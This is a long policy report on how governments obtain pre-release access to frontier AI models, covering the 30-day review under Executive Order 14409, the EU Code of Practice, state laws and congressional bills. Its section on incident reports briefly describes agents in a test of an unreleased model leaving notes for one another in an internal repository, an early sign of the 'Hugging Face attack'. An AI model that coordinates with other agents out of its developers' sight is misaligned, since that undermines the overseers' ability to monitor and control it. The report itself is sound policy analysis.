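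Neither passage contains a promise to supply a model before release. OpenAI was already sharing frontier models with the institute for safety evaluations, according to TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*, so the institute's access must rest on some earlier arrangement. The memorandum is also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", a standard legal phrase that leaves room for a separate contract on access or confidentiality but doesn't prove that one exists.

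Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were also at Bletchley when Sunak welcomed the companies' promise of deeper access. In his speech, he did not say when they would provide it, which versions of their models they would supply, or what would happen if one refused.

### The White House accord and the Paris Declaration

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Trump posted the two-page text on social media. The accord is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

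*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

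The information therefore goes to the company's own board. None of the four layers includes notice to government that a model is coming, access for an AI institute, or a duty to report an alarming result. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but the four layers include no reports to it. The accord could still help an institute indirectly, because a company that monitors a model throughout training will have results to hand over if officials ask and the company agrees.

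Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. The libertarian Cato Institute broadly welcomed this approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But if Congress enacted only these four steps, officials would still have no right to hear about a model before launch.

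Six weeks later, on 9 November, Britain and eight other governments signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The US government, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, comes closer to addressing early warning. Its signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and recognised the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" between companies and governments. A dangerous test result before launch could count as such a signal. But most of the passage concerns incidents, and the signatories left open whether they needed a new mechanism for cooperation.

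The Paris signatories were more cautious about testing. Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing arrangement gives testers three days could therefore keep that limit. Developers also committed to having a way to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, but not to using it when a government asks.

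### Checking the terms

To give ministers early warning, an agreement would need at least six terms: a minimum number of days, a trigger for notice, a description of the version to be supplied, a duty to wait for results, a right to tell ministers, and a remedy if the company breaks its promise.

A term can be missing from the public record because nobody agreed to it or because nobody published it. The Bletchley statement and the Paris Declaration are public in full, and neither contains a number of days, a duty to wait or a remedy. The announcements of the American agreements are short summaries of documents that may be much longer, so the agreements could contain terms the public doesn't know about. Officials do keep such terms secret. The White House finalised its testing framework under Executive Order 14409 in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework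 for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

| Term | American agreements, as announced | British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of days | Not disclosed | None in the passages on the institute |
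| Trigger for notice | Public release of "major new models" (2024), undefined | None in those passages |
| Version to be supplied | Often a reduced-safeguard version; any duty not disclosed | None in those passages |
| Duty to wait for results | Not disclosed | None in those passages |
| Right to tell ministers | Other agencies may join in tests; limits not disclosed | OpenAI's allows for sharing knowledge across government |
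| Remedy for breach | 2024 memoranda not legally binding; 2026 terms not disclosed | OpenAI's is not legally binding |

The Commons business committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the British government access to models. This suggests that Britain's agreements lack the most important terms, or at least that nobody could enforce them.

Suppose an institute gets working access to a model on a Monday and the company launches it that Friday, four days later. If set-up, testing, analysis and briefing take ten days, the minister hears of any danger six days after launch. The company has still kept its promise of access before release. With a minimum of 30 days' access, the minister would have had at least 20 days to act before launch.

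A duty to wait for results would be useful only if it also left time for a response, at least when the results are bad. Without that time, the company in the same case would have to wait until the tenth day, when the minister gets the briefing, but could launch that afternoon.

The American agreements refer to public release. If that is the only event that triggers access, a developer could use a model internally or give it to trusted partners without first giving the institute access. An agreement could avoid this by tying access to the end of pretraining or the first wide use inside the company, whichever comes first.

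An access agreement should also specify how close the test version must be to the version released, so that a company could not meet its promise by providing an early checkpoint.

Of the six rights, the right to tell ministers looks the best covered. Evaluators from across the American government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through an interagency taskforce, so the findings reach more than one office. It is less clear what anyone may do with them. If a confidentiality clause let officials brief a minister but not the companies that run the power grid, the minister would know about the danger but have few ways to prepare for it.

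In practice, the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is embarrassment. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a term they have never seen. An institute official who knew of a breach could complain publicly, but the institute would then risk losing access to that company's next model.

### Whether the terms should stay voluntary

The clear advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. The US institute had agreements with two leading developers within ten months of Bletchley. The EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year after that, and the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Britain has not passed the law it promised. Officials can also revise agreements quickly. CAISI renegotiated the older ones without waiting for Congress, and NIST said the agreements were drafted to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI.

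Supporters can also point to the quality of the access. In 2025 CAISI and the British institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, and both companies then described concrete improvements they had made as a result, according to NIST (2025). The companies had given the testers "deep system access" (quoted in Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). A law might not secure as much. It could force a company to provide a login, but it is harder to force engineers to explain how a safeguard works or suggest where it might be weak. A company that fears punishment may also supply only what the law requires.

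The 2025 work is good evidence that voluntary access works for repairing safeguards, where the interests of the company and the government largely coincide. The company gets free, skilled testers who find its security holes before criminals do. With early warning, their interests can conflict, because an alarming result may delay the company's launch. The 2025 work does not show how a developer would behave if testers asked for three more weeks while a rival was about to release a model.

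Voluntary terms also depend on every important developer agreeing to them. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not include all the frontier companies. It warned that the voluntary review under Order 14409 could also leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to identify the risks. The developer in the greatest hurry may be the most likely to decline, and its model may be the one officials most need to see. Duball reported that after the September accord, Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm.

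The argument from speed was stronger in 2023, when neither government had an institute with an established testing programme and a law could have taken years. Three years later, the institutes have experience of what they need, which should make a law easier to write.

Voluntary agreements can still be specific and public. Order 14409 is voluntary but specifies 30 days. An institute could publish the minimum window, the trigger and the model version it expects while keeping its test questions and results confidential. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an email from Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the lawsuit over the White House framework, who argued that secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. If the minimum is published, companies might treat it as the norm, and one that now gives six weeks might cut back to 30 days. An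 institute could reduce that risk by also publishing, after each launch, the date its access began.

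## The 30-day review window in the United States

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the federal government examine models with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other chosen organisations receive them. The American testing agreements do not publicly specify how many days early access lasts.

### What section 3 sets up

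Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure for developers. The Treasury led the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes the test as a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that officials can use to score different models. Officials use this process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold until it asks.

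Strictly read, the order has the NSA director decide only where to set the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the passage as also giving the director the final decision on whether each model has reached the threshold. The order names nobody else to make that decision.

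Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can then ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners will receive the model next. These partners are meant to use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access.

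The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and does not specify whether the days spent on that decision count towards the 30. Officials presumably have to run the benchmark on some version of the model to decide. That first test could give extra warning if the developer requests a decision early, but if the request comes a week before launch, the decision could use up most of the remaining time.

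Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and still release a model that worries the officials who tested it.

### From 90 days to 30

The administration started with a much longer window. Officials had been alarmed by how quickly Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber found and exploited software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, reported that a draft order called on developers to share models "at least 90 days before public release". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, based on a leaked copy of a draft, instead described access "up to 90 days" before wider release, which would not guarantee any particular number of days. Gizmodo's version is probably closer to the text because Axios was working from a summary, though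 more than one draft may have circulated.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but CyberScoop reported that he called off the signing hours before the announcement because he disliked parts of the order and feared it could harm American companies competing with China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, had reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI was said to support it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Two people with knowledge of the talks said some AI companies wanted a shorter review, such as 14 days, according to a report carried by KION, a local broadcaster.

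Trump approved the order on the evening of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted the 30-day window, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. LaCasse, writing for a privacy professionals' association, found that the signed order was nearly identical to the draft apart from the number of days. PPC Land noted that the draft already contained the clause against licensing. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result only a "minor win" for the technology industry, because the government would still define covered models and help choose who saw them early.

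Thirty days therefore looks like the result of bargaining rather than an estimate of how long the tests take. The reduction could leave much less time to act on a warning. If set-up, testing, analysis and briefing take 20 days in all, a full 90-day window would leave 70 days to act before trusted partners received the model, and a full 30-day window would leave ten. With 14 days, the minister would hear of the danger six days after the partners received the model.

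### When the 30 days start and end

The order's phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer that gave officials one day would still comply. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations. A full 30-day window before that release would have opened on 4 August. Access from 2 September would also have complied, but officials would barely have had time to connect the model to their test software before those organisations got it.

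The 30-day period is counted back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", not from its general release. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner. Many news reports omit the distinction between the two releases. For example, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the 30 days as coming before public release, and Scientific American described them as coming before companies release their models "more widely".

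On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Around 20 organisations received the model first, and the public debut followed 13 days later, on 9 July. The limited release came only 24 days after the order and before the August framework existed, so it did not test the finished procedure. But if a later model followed the same pattern, with a full 30-day window before the limited release, officials would first see it 43 days before the public could use it.

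Officials would have almost two more weeks to prepare for criminals getting the model on launch day, but the extra time would come too late to prevent a theft from one of the partners.

The wording leaves two other gaps. The 30 days precede the date a developer "plans" to release the model to partners, so a company that moves that release earlier shortens the review without breaking any rule in the order. The order also doesn't specify when the review ends if a developer skips the partners and releases the model generally. The framework may settle both points, but the White House has kept it private.

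### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies were essentially relying on memory. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from unnamed people's recollections, so some of the details may be wrong.

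The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, reports that a covered frontier model must be closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September a person familiar with the process told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. How this description fits with the NSA's classified threshold is not public. This uncertainty may not matter much once officials have a model to score, but a developer has to decide whether to come forward before then.

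The framework excludes models with open weights and rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, government advisers told companies that they would not start voluntary testing of such models for now. The exclusion probably changes little for foreign models. A Chinese developer, for example, has little reason to give the American government an unreleased model. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

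The loss is greater for American open models, because their developers could take part and a test before release is most useful for a model that nobody can recall. Some developers of open models wanted to be included because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Others thought that companies trying to catch up would benefit from facing fewer obstacles.

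Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release, instead of early-stage models. This makes the results more reliable but can shorten the window. If a developer finishes its near-final version ten days before partners are due to receive it, it would have to postpone the release to give officials 30 days. Officials could reduce this trade-off by practising on an earlier checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the final version, if the developer agreed to supply both.

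During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to mean that the developer's staff would lose some or all access to the model while the government examined it. That would reduce the risk of harm from internal use, as in the Hugging Face attack. But the limit would hinder a developer whose engineers use each new model to build the next one, which would give the developer a reason to keep the review short.

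Various officials, rather than a single office, would conduct the review. Three days after the White House meeting, companies still had questions about how to approach the government, who would see their models and how long a review would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios found in September that some of these questions were still open, and that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on harm caused by unreleased models. A White House official replied that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the framework".

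### The review of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest evidence that developers have used the new process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed shortly before the launch that the administration had reviewed the model. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review productive and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The article doesn't give the review's dates or length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, describes the company's safeguards and its own tests but doesn't mention the federal review.

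If the review began after the White House presented the framework on 4 August, it lasted at most 30 days, and possibly far fewer, before the first organisations received Astra. Officials may have seen the model before then, in which case the start of their review cannot be determined from the framework or the launch date.

The first public sign of danger came from OpenAI's own tests. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. Officials therefore knew of a possible problem at least 27 days before the launch, but OpenAI's announcement had also made it public. It is not publicly known whether officials learned anything more from the government's tests.

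The delay also came from OpenAI's policy, not the order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company held back parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company with a less cautious policy might have launched in August, and the order could not have made it wait.

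Federal access probably did not end when the review did. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the small group with full use of Astra's hacking abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to release the model to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days" after 3 September. The gap between partner access and public release was therefore short, and ministers could not count on the 13 extra days they had with GPT-5.6.

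Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week. A developer can go through the review without announcing it, so officials may have reviewed a model even if its developer has not said so. Early access also does not prove that officials used the new framework, because developers were already sharing models before August. Forlini noted, for instance, that Google disclosed on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch. To measure how well the window works, outsiders would need to know, for each review, when access began, when partners received the model and when it was generally released.

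### Objections to the order and the framework

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and wrote that secret, voluntary rules could not regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right also wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

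The administration's public defence has been brief. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, and that it was talking to "many more" companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn what American officials can detect. These reasons apply much less to the length of the review or where companies should write, and secrecy about those points could reduce the number of warnings. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that were not briefed may stay out because they don't know enough about the process. A small developer with an unexpectedly dangerous model is the kind of company that might not have been briefed.

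In October, the Federation of American Scientists criticised the NSA's double role. The same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and officials would have no reason to ask for the 30 days. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they all belong to the same administration, so consulting them is not an independent check.

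The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from the developers and already have secure facilities. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources. If that work took ten days of a 30-day window, the lost warning time could outweigh the gain in accuracy. The centres could avoid this by checking the benchmark between launches, using models the government has already tested. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even allied governments did not know in August whether they could qualify.

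The order's threshold also measures only cyber capability, so the 30-day provision would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework's reported phrase, "national security risks", may be broader, but outsiders can't tell without a definition. The US institute's agreements do cover biological and chemical dangers, so officials could still test such a model, though without a public number of days. The focus is narrower because the order is mainly about protecting computer systems and followed models whose hacking skills had worried officials. The Congressional Research Service saw it as part of a wider shift from AI safety, meaning making models follow human values, towards protection from threats such as cyber-attacks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those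 systems a target.

Other critics doubt that the process is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". 高 reported that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought a company could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security risk in its model. The administration can point to section 3(c), which rejects compulsory licensing outright. LaCasse quoted a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, who described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

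The order disclaimed any power to license models, but the events of June, within a month of it, support the critics. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and did not want it to become usual. On the same day, the government let Anthropic offer its Mythos 5 model to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, two weeks after forcing the company to suspend it.

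A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". This pressure may bring more developers into the review, which helps early warning. But a company can stay in favor by offering five days as easily as 30, and officials who want more time have to negotiate for it as the launch date approaches.

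## Laws that require notice before release

A developer that gives officials one day with its model complies with Executive Order 14409. A law could set a minimum that no company can negotiate down as its launch date approaches. Its value as early warning would depend on what the government must receive and how many days before release. The EU and California already have binding rules for frontier developers, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three, the main report on a new model can arrive as late as launch day.

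### What Brussels receives

The AI Act treats the powerful models that developers report through Article 52 training notices as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that developers must test and secure these models and report serious incidents. Most of the deadlines are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led the work on its Safety and Security chapter. Companies can sign this chapter to help show that they comply with the Act.

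A signatory must first write a framework for how it assesses its models' risks and decides whether those risks are acceptable. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of its training notice, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the EU market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A company that meets each deadline on the last possible day therefore delivers its framework about a week before release.

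Most companies would have to deliver the framework much sooner. In the earlier example, a company uses a cluster of 100,000 chips and releases its model 150 days after training starts. The company can send its training notice no later than about day 17, so it must finalise the framework by day 45. The AI Office has the framework by day 52, 98 days before release.

The framework must include a forecast, though it contains no test results for the new model. For the risks it sorts into tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Officials could use that estimate to start preparations that take a long time. However, one framework covers all of a company's models, and the company may go up to 12 months before reassessing it, so the forecast could be well out of date when a particular model launches.

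The Model Report contains the evidence about the model itself. Before release, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and conclude that the risks are acceptable. The report gives the reasons for that conclusion, describes the safeguards and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. Signatories must submit it "by the time they place a model on the market", so the AI Office may not receive it until the day of the launch.

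The company can take another 15 business days (three weeks) if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In that case, it must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it accepted the risks and describing any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The full account of the tests and safeguards can arrive 21 days after the model goes on sale.

A Model Report may be more useful as a warning about the next model. It must describe, in general terms, how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the abilities of future versions may differ. The company must usually update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. If the company changes a released model enough to need a new assessment, it must complete that assessment before the new version goes on sale, but it can send the AI Office's copy up to five business days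 later.

All these deadlines depend on when a model is released in the EU. A company that launches in the United States first could send its Model Report to the EU weeks after Americans start using the model.

### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

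Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under the Act, but the Code's deadlines don't bind them. They have to show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. Meta, for example, must still assess a model with systemic risk, but it has not promised to send a Model Report by launch day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely.

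Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. For models already on the market when the duties began, the rules become enforceable a year later, in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Code is voluntary, so fines apply only to breaches of the Act.

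The AI Office's August requests for information were the first use of these powers. The office's power to evaluate a model could give officials working access to it, which a report can't provide. But the Act reserves that power for cases where a company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or where the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Act does not set aside time for officials to test each model before launch.

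### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and imposes stricter duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The state has no right to receive the report earlier or to use the model.

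The report may be due earlier if trusted partners get the model before the public does. The law treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving partners a model to fix their own networks probably counts as deployment. If so, the report on GPT-5.6 was due at the model's limited release, 13 days before its public release.

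Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries can arrive before a model is released. If a company starts using a model internally 60 days before release, there is about a two-in-three chance that a quarterly summary falls within those 60 days. Otherwise, the state learns about the internal risks after the model is public.

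New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now closely follows California's law. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments removed the ban but kept the requirement to publish a report before or at release. They also made a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for overseeing developers.

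Illinois lawmakers passed a transparency bill for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Reports after an incident

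These laws set deadlines of days or hours for reporting harm. Under the EU Code, a company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

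An incident report usually comes too late to be a warning about the model involved, unless the incident happens during testing, as the Hugging Face attack did. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

Whether officials would hear about such a case depends on how the law defines an incident. The attack fits the Code's five-day category, although a company could argue that the Code doesn't cover a model not yet on the market. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The notes in May, which were the earliest sign, would probably not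 have met any of these definitions.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create similar duties nationwide. It would require companies to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A company that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone publication, but it would have to send the report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security by the day of that release. Officials would then have the report from the confidential release to partners until general release.

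The bill also defines an incident more broadly. Three of its four triggers don't require harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out. Loss of control is enough, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning of it.

The largest developers would have to hire an independent assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to their records, staff and systems. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor would report to the department at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that a model's new abilities had invalidated an earlier finding. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's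 development, release or internal use.

This could produce a warning before launch, because the assessor's work covers internal use. But the bill sets no minimum number of days between an assessment and a release, so an assessor that reports every six months could miss a model entirely. The system would also take a long time to start, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would then have at least a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

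Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, announced his Secure AI Development Act in July. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into commerce. Developers would have to hand over the weights and the software needed to run the model, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) by the law firm King & Spalding. Sen. Warner's office (2026) described this as a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models.

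The 21-day notice period is nine days shorter than the maximum under Order 14409, but it is a minimum. If set-up, testing, analysis and briefing took ten days, ministers would have at least 11 days to act before release, but if those steps took 20 days, ministers could have as little as one day. The developer could launch on day 21 without approval, even if the NSA hadn't finished, and would not have to fix any problems the tests found.

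The bill's enforcement is also weak. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day a model is on sale without the guidance that the tests produce. But the attorney general would first have to notify the company and give it seven days to comply. A company could launch without warning, wait for the notice, and hand the model over within the week. The NSA would then start testing after the public had the model.

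On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another mandatory-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, but the bill could still go to an ordinary vote. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

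An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would require more than notice. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer had taken part in an Energy Department testing programme, with a penalty of $1 million a day. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who introduced S. 2938, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

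Other efforts had not got as far. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal testing role (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

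The House was also moving slowly. Its committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). All the federal bills described here were still proposals at the start of December. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

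### Britain's missing bill

The British government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek a law covering the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government has not passed such a law, and it has since moved the institute closer to ministers, into the Cabinet Office.

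Kyle's plan would have made companies' promises legally binding. It might not have produced more warning, because no published British agreement sets a minimum notice period in days. Parliament would have to add one itself.

### Whether a law would give ministers more time

Of these measures, only Warner's July bill would require both a working copy of the model and a fixed minimum number of days before release. Under the laws already in force, ministers can get no usable warning time even though the duty is binding. Whether a law helps depends on its deadline, and legislators in the EU, California and New York all let developers wait until launch day.

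The main objection to an earlier deadline is that it slows releases. A 21-day minimum would delay a launch by at most three weeks, and by less if the company ran its own final checks at the same time. Three weeks matters when leading companies are only a few months apart, but every company selling in the United States would face the same wait. The delays add up if the rule covers each update. A company that releases six new versions a year would have a version under review for up to 126 days a year. Security teams that want to use the new model to find flaws in their own systems would also have to wait, unless the law let trusted partners use it during the review.

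Fixed thresholds are a more serious problem, and the FRONTIER Act handles it badly because officials could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but not lower it as algorithms improve. Warner's bill avoids this by defining a frontier model according to what it can do, or could do after modification, and having a board at NIST keep the tests up to date. But as with the NSA's classified test, a company may not know whether its model is covered until it has a model to test.

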